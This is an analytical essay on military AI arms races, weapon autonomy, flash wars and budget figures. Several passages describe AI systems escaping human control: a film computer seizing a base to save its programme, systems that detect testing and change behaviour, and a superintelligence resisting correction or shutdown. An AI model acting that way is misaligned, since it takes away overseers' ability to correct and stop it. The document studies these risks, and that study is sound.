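# Could a race for military AI and super-soldiers end in catastrophe?

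## The scenario and the claims inside it

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, including office software, target-selection systems and weapons that steer themselves. An arms race is a rivalry in which states build up or improve weapons mainly in response to each other. Human enhancement is the use of drugs, devices, implants or genetic changes to raise a healthy person's abilities above their normal level. A super-soldier is a soldier with abilities beyond the human range, usually because of lasting changes to the body or brain. Film-makers and some commentators combine these in one story about how a disastrous war might start.

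In outline, the scenario begins with two governments that each suspect the other of secretly building better soldiers. Neither can inspect the other's laboratories, so each assumes the worst and funds its own programme. Surgeons fit volunteers with brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain, send signals to it, or both. An AI system uses the implants to direct the soldiers' attention, dull their fear and pick their targets. It works as a closed loop, measuring the brain and adjusting its own stimulation without waiting for a person. Engineers on both sides ask for another year of tests, but their ministers have heard that the rival will deploy by spring and give them six weeks. Then, during a border crisis, the system stops responding to commands. Officers order the soldiers back, but the soldiers keep advancing. The other side's system responds in kind, and the war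 that follows kills millions.

Two films tell versions of this scenario, though neither matches it closely. In *Universal Soldier: The Return* (1999), a military computer linked to super-soldiers through their neural implants learns that budget cuts will end the programme and sends the soldiers to seize the base. In *The Machine* (2013), British defence scientists on the brink of war with China fit brain-injured soldiers with implants and build a conscious android, and the android and the soldiers turn on the people in charge. The computer in the first film rebels over a shrinking budget, which is close to the opposite of an arms race, and neither film's disaster results from cutting tests short to beat a rival.

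A film can show that a chain of events is possible, at least in the sense that people can picture it, but not how likely it is. Detail makes people worse at judging likelihood, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in a 1983 paper. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although its scenario could not be more likely than the first, since it required the same break in relations and an invasion as well.

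### Five claims and their product

The scenario contains at least five claims:

1. States race. Governments build up military AI mainly because their rivals do.
2. Enhanced soldiers are part of that race.
3. Racing lowers safety. Governments or their contractors drop tests and safeguards that they would otherwise have kept.
4. Commanders lose control of what they have fielded.
5. The failure grows into a catastrophe before anyone contains it.

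It is easy to accept some of these and reject others. Someone might think that states are plainly racing and that contractors plainly cut corners, and still expect a runaway weapon to wreck a few vehicles and then run out of battery. Someone else might worry a great deal about the fifth claim and find the second one silly. (Armed forces do pay for enhancement research, though paying for research is a long way from fielding the soldiers in the films.)

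The probability of the whole story is the product of five conditional probabilities. Each has to assume that the earlier claims already hold:

P(story) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4)

If the five claims had probabilities of 80%, 30%, 50%, 20% and 10%, to use invented numbers, their product would be 0.24%, or about one in 400, even though two of the claims are at least as likely as not.

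The probability of each claim must be conditional on the claims before it. Loss of control is presumably more likely in a world where governments have already cut their tests, so a figure for claim 4 taken from peacetime conditions would be too low. Anyone can also make an event look improbable, deliberately or not, by splitting it into many steps and giving each a modest-sounding number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. It usually happens because people forget to update the later numbers, or forget that the event could also come about some other way.

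The catastrophe could certainly happen without super-soldiers. Drone swarms, missile defences or software that gives a president a false warning could take their place. A hacker could also take over a weapon even if its makers had tested it with great care and had no rival in mind. Without claim 2, and with the other invented numbers unchanged, the product rises from 0.24% to 0.8%, so requiring super-soldiers cuts the probability by 70%. The total risk is the sum over all such routes, less any overlap, and the super-soldier scenario is only one of them. Doubting claim 2 because that scenario seems far-fetched is reasonable, but it hardly reduces the risk from the other routes.

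### Why states that want peace might still race

In 1950, the German-American political scientist John Herz gave the standard explanation for arms races, which he named the security dilemma. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each arms for its own safety. Its neighbours can see its weapons but not its intentions, so they feel less safe and arm as well. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both sides end up spending more without being any safer, though perhaps neither ever wanted a fight.

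In a well-known 1978 article, the American international relations scholar Robert Jervis asked why this spiral is vicious in some periods and mild in others, and identified two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. When attack does, waiting is dangerous and each side has reason to strike first. The second is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. When they can, a peaceful state can buy fortifications, which eases tension a little. The worst case is when attack has the advantage and weapons look the same whatever their purpose.

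Military AI seems to score badly on the second variable. The image-recognition software that helps an interceptor find an incoming drone can also help an attack drone find a tank, and satellites cannot inspect code the way they can count missile silos. Much the same is true of enhancement, since a drug that keeps a sentry awake also works for a raider. It is much harder to say whether AI favours attack or defence.

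The security dilemma is only one explanation of arms races. A state may also arm because it wants its neighbour's territory, or because its defence firms have influence in parliament. Reassuring the other side will not stop a buildup driven by either of these motives.

### Careful or fast

The prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950, reduces the problem to a single choice. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to develop a new weapon carefully or fast, without seeing the other's decision. The table ranks each state's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first in each cell.

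| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from being careful and 4 from going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 from being careful and 2 from going fast. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 2, when they could each have had 3 by both being careful. Neither government has to be stupid or wicked for this to happen, and telling them about the problem does not change their incentives.

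But the result depends heavily on the numbers. If both governments fear an accident in their own arsenals more than they value a lead, the 3 and the 4 change places. Each government then does best to be careful if the other is careful, though it should still move fast if the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Jervis used it alongside the prisoner's dilemma. It is far more hopeful, because both governments can stay careful as long as each trusts the other to do so.

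Both versions also assume a safety-speed trade-off, in which taking care slows a competitor down or reduces performance. That is sometimes true, but testing also helps engineers find faults that make a weapon less effective, such as a tendency to hit its own side. Researchers have built formal models of races that vary these assumptions, and their results change with them.

### Who picks the target

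"Directed by an AI", in the scenario, could mean several quite different things, and claim 4 depends on which.

Decision-support software is at the lower end. It sorts sensor data, flags possible targets or proposes a plan, and a person decides whether anyone fires. The software can still greatly influence what happens, but it is not itself a weapon, so it falls outside the main American policy on the subject, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which covers only weapon systems. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and it predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official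 replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible, because the passage on AI comes from a chapter about the future.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. Under the directive, it can find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target. This class includes "fire and forget" missiles. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones' AI could correct their course after losing the radio link, prioritise targets by camera and detonate on impact.

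An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to the Turkish news outlet Anews, the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Anews also notes that a human may make every targeting decision for a remotely piloted drone, and that an autonomous weapon may contain no AI. Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radars on its own in the early 1990s. A more recent candidate is the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025 and that can reportedly complete an attack without an operator.

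The Pentagon treats operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons. Operator-supervised weapons select and attack targets by themselves while a person watches and can stop the attack. Academics usually say these weapons have a human "on the loop", and that a weapon has a human "in the loop" if a person must approve the attack first.

The boundaries are less firm than the definitions suggest. Just Security complains that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly an operator must define a target group. That is only partly fair, since the directive does rule out a general class such as one model of tank. But Just Security also describes a harder case, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against one formation of tanks, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear from the definition whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks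 one by one.

A weapon's level of autonomy can also depend more on the orders for using it than on the machine. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission alone. The company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, and its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. The same aircraft therefore fits all the weapon categories above, depending on how its owner runs it. Analysts and the Turkish manufacturer STM still disagree about whether the Kargu-2 drone attacked retreating forces autonomously in Libya. A government under pressure in a military AI race could make some of its weapons more autonomous by changing a setting or a rule, without building anything new, and its rivals would have trouble seeing whether it had done so.

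American policy does not rule out that step. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, as the Washington think tank CSIS stressed before the 2023 revision in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The revised directive still calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against incoming attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has never directly denied it. The White House ordered an update of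 the directive in 2026, so some of this wording may change.

The scenario's soldiers fit awkwardly into the scheme. The directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. A soldier who pulls the trigger while an AI system stimulates his brain would presumably count as an operator, and his rifle would not count as autonomous, even if little of the judgement was his own.

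### Loss of control and catastrophe

Loss of control here means that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it before it does harm they would have prevented. A missile that nobody can recall is still under control in this sense if it flies to the target its operator chose, because nothing needed correcting.

A system can meet this definition without having a will of its own. The U.S. Department of Defense lists coding errors, jamming, decoys, enemy hacking and human error among the causes of weapon failure, and any of them could make commanders lose control of a system. Loss of control also differs from poor alignment, which means that an AI system does not reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Commanders can still control a badly aligned system if its off switch works, but they may lose control of two well-aligned systems that react to each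 other faster than officers can follow.

The Pentagon says it aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, rather than eliminate them entirely. This is reasonable, since any weapon that fires carries some risk. But officials decide what is acceptable, and they may well accept more risk when they think they are losing a race.

A catastrophe here means a war that kills millions or more, or a lasting loss of human control over armed force. This threshold is deliberately high, so a drone strike that kills a hundred people at a wedding falls far short of it, though it is horrific and possibly a crime. Loss of control counts whatever the death toll, but it must last. An arsenal that no government could ever switch off again would qualify, but an army losing control of its weapons for an afternoon would not.

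## Three views of the danger

Almost everyone who writes about military AI thinks it could go badly wrong, but they disagree about how. Some fear the race itself, others fear losing it, and a third group thinks the public has confused two technologies and fears the wrong one.

### The race itself is the danger

People who hold the first view want to explain how governments could end up with a danger that none of them chose. Their argument runs roughly like this:

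1. A government that expects to lose a war will accept a serious risk of accident to avoid losing it.
2. When one side automates part of its forces, the other has less time to react, so it automates too.
3. Automated forces sometimes make mistakes, and two of them facing each other can turn a mistake into a battle before anyone steps in.
4. Rivals who race therefore take on more risk than either wanted. Since both have done it, neither is much further ahead.

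Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, made this argument with colleagues in 2023. In their account, control passes to AI gradually, without any government deciding to remove people from the process. Officers first ask an AI system for advice and find it better than their own judgment. Then a new weapon shortens the warning time before an attack. The officers let the system order retaliation, because the enemy could otherwise destroy their forces before they reached a decision. The other side does the same. One day a system mistakenly detects an attack and fires, the enemy's system retaliates, and the war is over before anyone has found the fault.

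Hendrycks and colleagues call this a flash war, in which automated systems interact to start or escalate fighting faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another wiped about a trillion dollars off share values in minutes, though prices soon recovered. Automatic retaliation also has a partial precedent in MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency program that, according to a 2014 leak, would detect a cyberattack and strike back without human approval.

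Why would sane leaders hand over so much? Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who believe that automating carries a 10% chance of disaster, and that holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. Let D be the harm of the disaster and L the harm of defeat, and assume, generously, that automating removes the danger of defeat altogether. The leaders will then automate whenever

0.10 × D < 0.99 × L

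or, in other words, whenever they think disaster less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. A government that expects defeat to destroy its nation might well think so. But its rival does the same sum. If both automate, their advantages roughly cancel and each is about as likely to lose as before. They have only added the risk of disaster. With an independent 10% chance on each side, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

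This argument depends heavily on the 99% chance of defeat. If the chance were 20%, the leaders would automate only if they thought disaster less than twice as bad as defeat, which is hard to believe of anything close to human extinction. So the argument is much stronger for a country that is losing a war, or thinks it is about to, than for one at peace. But the fear behind it exists in peacetime too. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, describe Washington and Beijing as aware of the risks of advanced AI, yet each worried that restraint would give the other an advantage.

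Automation could also make leaders more willing to start a war, because fewer of their own soldiers would die. Remotely piloted drones already have this effect, but they need operators and a radio link that the enemy can jam. Building up a country's forces does not protect it from its own mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former U.S. secretary of the navy, who observed that deterrence discourages attacks but not accidents.

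Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, look well beyond today's weapons to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent humans, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would be far more capable still. AI systems that were good at AI research could build better successors, which could do the same, so ASI might arrive soon after AGI. The authors see three risks in an American race with China to build such systems.

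One danger is that the United States could lose the race, since at most one country can win and nothing guarantees which. This is the weakest part of the paper, and by itself it might persuade a government to race harder. It makes more sense alongside the paper's doubt that China is racing at all. The paper argues that there is less secrecy and there are fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and that China's public words and conduct show no obvious sign that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. If this is right, the United States could start a race by announcing one, and then lose it.

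The paper also gives several reasons why military AI could lead to war. Faster weapons leave less time for decisions in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power that feared losing its arsenal to a sudden strike might let a machine decide whether to launch. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating retaliation, is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each expect to win the same war. Either might also attack while it still had a chance if it feared that its rival was about to gain a permanent lead, perhaps with AI that could find enemy submarines.

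Rendall and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in that last argument. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks on a rival's AI programme might fail, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing another nuclear power's data centres. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a government can be quick to use force even if its fears are unfounded, and that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 rather than let its rival gain a decisive advantage. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

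The authors consider losing control of ASI itself to be the new risk. They argue that developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. Advanced systems can now often tell when someone is testing them, and some change their behaviour in response. More resources and no interruptions would help with almost any goal. The authors conclude that a superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist anybody who tried to correct it or switch it off, even if it was not conscious and hated no one.

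Racing adds to this danger because, the authors say, AGI is quicker and easier to develop without regard for safety. A race leaves less time for alignment research and takes money and staff away from it. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Another problem is the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides for everybody. Suppose five developers independently judge whether a dangerous step is safe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one of them takes the step is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

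Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same fear. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build up a healthy lead so that it could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan depends on China not attacking while it falls behind, and on the United States then being able to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. The United States must also want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home.

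They would prefer governments to work on alignment and share the results freely, since no state gains when a rival loses control of ASI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The war argument applies, at least in part, to AI that armed forces could have soon, while the loss-of-control argument depends on a machine that nobody has built. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts collectively estimated an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that many now expect this much sooner, but that is still a forecast.

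### Falling behind is the danger

In the second view, the danger is falling behind a rival. Its holders believe that forces that use AI well will beat forces that do not, and that China will build such forces whatever the United States does. They also believe that governments start wars when they expect to win. If all of that is true, the safest policy for the United States is to be visibly ahead, and a slow, careful programme might make war more likely.

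Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, gave the official US view at a SpaceX site in Brownsville, Texas, on 12 January 2026. His department, which the Trump administration renamed from the Department of Defense, published a video, *Hegseth Speaks During Arsenal of Freedom Stop at SpaceX Facility* (2026), and a transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He complained that the United States was running a "peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran a wartime arms race. He said that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He did not explain what he meant by alignment, or how imperfect it could get before its impacts outweighed the risks of moving too slowly.

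He did explain how he meant to go faster. The department would measure how quickly its leading AI projects deployed their systems and report the results at least monthly. He listed testing and evaluation among the barriers to progress, along with contracting and data sharing, and set up a team that could waive any requirement Congress had not written into law. He said the purpose was a force "more ready to deter" and, if necessary, to win.

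There is a decent argument for some of this. A three-year test can also lead to deaths, because soldiers may have to fight with the old weapon in the meantime, and nobody counts those deaths as failures of the testing office. Hegseth also wanted quarterly mock battles with AI-coordinated swarms, so that units could fail early and learn. SpaceX develops rockets in much the same way. But the method depends on failures that engineers can see and survive, such as an expensive rocket explosion over the sea. A fault that appears only when two hostile swarms meet might not show up in any exercise.

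Palmer Luckey, who founded the drone-maker Anduril, made a fuller argument for deterrence in his TED talk *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III* (2025). He described a surprise Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which American ships are too few and too slow, the United States runs out of precision munitions in eight days, and Taiwan falls within weeks. Then he told the story again with AI-driven drones already stationed nearby. They launch within seconds, intercept the bombers and missiles, and help stop the landing before any Chinese soldier gets ashore. He thinks China would not attempt the invasion if it knew this would happen.

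His case for autonomy rests mainly on numbers. He said China has the world's largest navy and 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. America cannot match that with crewed ships and does not want to send millions of people to fight, so it needs many cheap weapons that do not each require an operator. Remote control would not solve the problem, because there would be too few operators and the enemy could jam the link.

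Luckey also made a moral case for AI weapons. He saw no moral high ground in using a mine that cannot tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour when AI might be able to. He thinks people should judge each weapon by whether it is ethical and whether somebody takes responsibility for it, rather than rule out all AI weapons. He added that if the United States does not lead, authoritarian governments will, and they will not share its scruples.

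Luckey has an obvious financial interest in military AI, which he acknowledges. In a Hoover Institution (2026) interview, the host, Peter Robinson, put Anduril's revenue at about $1 billion in 2024 and a projected $4.3 billion in 2026, and its value at around $60 billion. Luckey told the audience that he was "the guy making billions of dollars" and that they should not trust him but ask the airmen who fly his company's FQ-44, an uncrewed fighter jet. That is good advice, but airmen can only report how the aircraft performs in exercises, not how it would perform against a Chinese equivalent.

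Robinson had put that worry to Luckey. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, wrote late in life that nobody could tell what would happen when AI fighter planes on both sides met. Luckey replied that Kissinger was probably thinking of chatbots. He said that the AI that flies a fighter is radically different, and that engineers can build it to respond the same way every time.

This answers only half of Kissinger's point. A program that always does the same thing in the same situation can still do the wrong thing every time. Two such programs, written by enemies who keep their code secret from each other, can also cause a fight that neither side's engineers expected. Trading programs did not need to behave randomly to cause the Flash Crash.

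Luckey's own account of China raises another difficulty. He told the Hoover Institution audience that China gets perhaps ten times as much for its development money as America does, and has the world's best battery engineers. Yet he wants to counter China's numbers with mass production, and cheap drones are largely batteries, motors and electronics. He replies that Americans are still far better at inventing things. But he also says that China copies American inventions quickly, and he hopes that tighter secrecy over patents might delay this by a year, or perhaps three. America would have to keep renewing such a short lead, and each time somebody would ask to shorten the tests.

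### Two problems under one name

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked on military technology at the Pentagon, think the public debate starts from confused definitions. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 14 October 2026, they argue that autonomous weapons raise different problems from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots). The term "autonomous weapon" is itself unclear. It might suggest a cruise missile that can navigate without GPS or a robot that decides for itself whom to kill, and a law meant for the robot could easily apply to the missile as well.

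Their first premise is that autonomy is old and comes in degrees. The American inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. built an "electric dog" that followed a light in 1916, and promised that the same idea would guide torpedoes. In Vietnam, American aircraft dropped bombs that steered themselves onto bridges. In the 1980s the Pentagon fielded the Patriot air-defence missile and rapid-fire guns that protect ships, which can both detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person. In Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz said that about 40 armed forces had deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. If such weapons tended to run out of control and start wars, there would presumably be evidence of it by now.

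Horowitz and Kahn also do not yet see what a large language model would add to an autonomous weapon. A computer inside a weapon has a narrow job, and engineers want it to do only that job. Large language models are general-purpose systems that produce text in answer to almost any request, so using one would require more testing because engineers would have far more possible behaviour to check.

The last premise is that armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable weapons. Horowitz and Kahn call proof that a weapon works effectively "a precondition to using it". If they are right, the trade-off between safety and speed is weaker for weapons than people who fear the race assume.

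The Council on Foreign Relations article concludes that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is and how a commander means to use it, rather than apply fears from the debate about superintelligence. It also separates three decisions. Leaders decide whether to begin a military operation. Commanders and their staffs then choose targets, sometimes using AI software. Finally, operators use particular weapons, which may be more or less autonomous. A drone that selects which tank to attack belongs to this last stage and plays no part in the decision to go to war.

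This is a serious objection to the flash-war story, in which a machine in effect makes the first decision. That could happen only if a government had connected its warning systems to weapons that could attack another country without anyone's approval, and a swarm of drones over a battlefield is not connected in that way. But Horowitz does see a danger in the middle stage. Schneider sums up Horowitz's view as a worry less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much. A commander who believes a wrong display can start a disaster even if all the weapons work properly.

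Horowitz also has a stake in the argument, though not a commercial one. He oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, so he is partly defending his own policy. Some of the evidence fits his view less well than the rest.

The long record comes mostly from defensive weapons with simple targets, such as missiles heading for a ship. Even so, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Attack drones that look for vehicles among civilian traffic have a much shorter record and a harder task. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Ukraine's Bumblebee drone can finish an attack alone once a person has chosen the target, but current autonomous weapons have short battery lives and are less accurate than skilled humans. This may support Horowitz and Kahn, since armed forces have kept people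 involved while the machines perform worse, but the temptation to remove those people will be greater when the machines perform better.

The border between the two technologies may also be moving. Transformer describes a $100 million Pentagon prize for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. SpaceX and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reportedly both made pitches. A language model could turn a spoken order into instructions for a swarm without choosing any targets, so this does not refute Horowitz and Kahn. But it would put a general-purpose model between an officer and his weapons, and a misunderstood order could have serious consequences.

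A general who wants a reliable drone may not wait for proof that it works, because he also wants it before the war starts. Hegseth presumably wants reliable weapons as much as Horowitz does, but he still called testing a barrier.

### The facts that divide them

Much depends on what China would do if the United States slowed down. Rendall and colleagues think that American talk of a race could help to create one, while Hegseth and Luckey take China's buildup as given. If China would pursue its programmes whatever the United States did, people who hold the first view would have to concede that American restraint alone would not stop the race and might cause the United States to lose it. They could still fear accidents, but they would need a verified agreement with China, which is much harder to get than a change in American policy. If China mostly reacts to what Americans do, the second view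 is harder to defend, because speeches like Hegseth's would help to produce the threat they describe.

Another dispute is whether a lead in the race deters anyone. Luckey and his opponents share a theory of why wars start. He says that countries go to war only when they disagree about who will win, and Rendall and colleagues fear AI partly because it could cause such disagreement.

James Fearon's 1995 theory of war shows why both can appeal to the same idea. Suppose that countries A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, and that war would cost them a and b. If A thinks it has a probability p of winning, it will accept any share of at least p − a without fighting. If B thinks that A's probability is q, it will offer A up to q + b. They can settle peacefully only if

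p − q ≤ a + b

so their disagreement about who would win must be no greater than the total cost of the war. Take costs of 0.1 each. If A puts its chances at 60% and B puts A's chances at 50%, the gap is 0.1 and they can make a deal. If A says 70% and B says 40%, the gap is 0.3 and they cannot.

Luckey hopes that a visibly stronger force would close the gap and make attacking more damaging to China. But AI could also widen the gap and make fighting less damaging. Rivals cannot easily inspect each other's software, and if a company updates its weapons as quickly as code, as Luckey boasts of doing, its enemies have very little time to notice how good those weapons are. Anduril also has a second showroom that only governments may visit. Weapons without crews make fighting less damaging to the side that uses them, at least in soldiers' lives.

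Luckey's rule also has an exception. A country that expects to be much weaker in five years may attack now, even if both sides agree about today's odds, because its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its advantage later. Rendall and colleagues worry about this kind of preventive war.

If rivals could not see each other's advantages in AI, or if those advantages lasted only a year or two, Hegseth and Luckey would have to concede that speed does little to deter rivals and that any safety given up for it is largely wasted. If the advantages were clear and lasting, their opponents would have to admit that some racing prevents wars, and weigh those wars against the accidents. Neither side seems to have made that comparison yet. Kritski and Almeida's remark that AI is not a race with a finish line counts somewhat against a lasting lead, although they argue this rather than measure it.

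The first view depends on competition making armed forces less careful, while the third depends on it not doing so, at least with weapons. If generals under pressure kept up their tests, and new weapons failed no more often than old ones, Hendrycks and colleagues would have to concede that this part of the race wastes money without making weapons less safe. If generals dropped their tests, Horowitz and Kahn would have to concede that self-interest does not protect people well enough, and that somebody outside the armed forces should check the weapons.

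Hegseth is less open to criticism here, because he has already accepted some loss of safety. But he would have to say how much, because delay cannot be worse than a fault at every level of risk, and a defence minister who won't set a limit can't tell when he has passed it.

Finally, the third view depends on the two technologies staying reasonably separate. If narrow programs keep running the weapons and people keep making the large decisions, then losing control of superintelligence is mainly a problem for AI companies and the governments that regulate them. People who fear that loss of control would have to concede that a treaty on autonomous drones would do little to prevent it. But if general-purpose models begin to choose targets, advise on whether to go to war or pass orders to swarms, their faults become military faults. Horowitz and Kahn would then have to accept that the two debates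 had merged, at least for those uses, and that decades of experience with ships' guns were little guide to them.

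## Whether states are in a military AI arms race

Hegseth calls military AI a race, while Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. Part of the disagreement is over the term "arms race", which people apply to anything from naval rivalries to companies releasing competing chatbots. Political scientists define it more strictly, and in 2021 an American analyst found that military AI did not meet one of their definitions.

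### Wallace's test

Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, used a definition that Michael D. Wallace had published in a 1979 article on arms races and escalation. Wallace required four things:

- Two or more nations increase their military spending at the same time and at abnormal rates.
- Their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
- Their capabilities are roughly comparable.
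- The growth comes from their military competition, and not from domestic causes that have nothing to do with it.

Wallace also specified what rate of growth in military spending is abnormal. Budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grew by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%. A budget that grows by 5% a year doubles in about 14 years, and one that grows by 20% doubles in less than four. Scharre's classic examples of arms races are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

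Scharre thought the United States and China were arguably comparable rivals whose policies depended on each other, but that military spending on AI was too low to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies spent far more, but mostly not on weapons. Scharre also objected that AI is not a weapon and is more like electricity or the combustion engine.

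The 0.7% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wallace's test is about growth and one year's share of a budget doesn't measure growth. American spending on military AI could have been doubling every year and still have been 0.7% of the total in 2020. The figure does show that AI spending was too small to make the whole budget grow at the pace of an arms race, since doubling it would have raised the total by only 0.7%.

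Scharre thought "security dilemma" described the competition better than "arms race", but he worried that talk of a race would lead governments to cut tests short. He also feared the spiral that Hendrycks and colleagues later described, in which each side automates to keep up with the other. Such a contest might barely show up in budgets, because governments can join it by changing the rules for weapons they already own.

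### The figures for 2027

The sums have grown considerably since 2021. In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for defence in the fiscal year 2027, $350 billion of it in a separate package. The best official guide to the AI funding is the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which covers that package. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* gives a clearer picture of what Congress might provide. China's spending is much harder to determine because the budgets are classified. Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian could offer only the opinion of some researchers in *US, China race to build AI weapons*, a New York Times report from April 2026.

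| Item | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. military AI research, 2020 | $5 billion | Outside estimate, cited by Scharre |
| U.S. drones, counter-drone defences and support, 2027 | $53.6 billion | Official request, Department of War |
| U.S. government-owned AI computing, 2027 | $46 billion | Official request, Department of War |
| U.S. "AI-Enabled Deterrence", 2027 | $2.4 billion | Official request, details classified |
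| U.S. drones and counter-drone defences, 2027 | $6.2 billion | Senate committee's bill, not law, MeriTalk |
| Chinese military AI, 2021 | More than $1.6 billion a year | Outside estimate by Georgetown University researchers |
| Chinese military AI, 2026 | "Comparable" to the United States | Some researchers' opinion, Frenkel and colleagues |

The American request for technology and autonomy comes to $102.5 billion, including another $500 million for AI projects. The total is 7% of the Pentagon's $1.45 trillion share of the request, ten times the share Scharre cited. But the new categories are much wider. The drone money includes $13.5 billion for logistics and $14.4 billion for defences against drones. Only $4.5 billion is for the software and control systems that would let unmanned vehicles work together, which is the part closest to AI.

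*Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small Pentagon office for drones, would get $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million the year before. This roughly 240-fold increase is misleading because the request brings all the department's unmanned efforts together for the first time, as a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose. In ExecutiveGov's fairer comparison, spending on drones and counter-drone technology would triple in a year to more than $74 billion, which is still abnormal growth by Wallace's standard.

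Wallace measured total military spending, though, and the US total now depends on Congress. Bloomberg Government put the whole request at 42% above the current budget, which implies a current budget of about $1.06 trillion. According to DefenseScoop (2026), $1.15 trillion of the request would go through the ordinary annual process. The other $350 billion would go through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. If Congress approved only the $1.15 trillion, the budget would rise by about 9% before adjusting for inflation, which is below Wallace's threshold.

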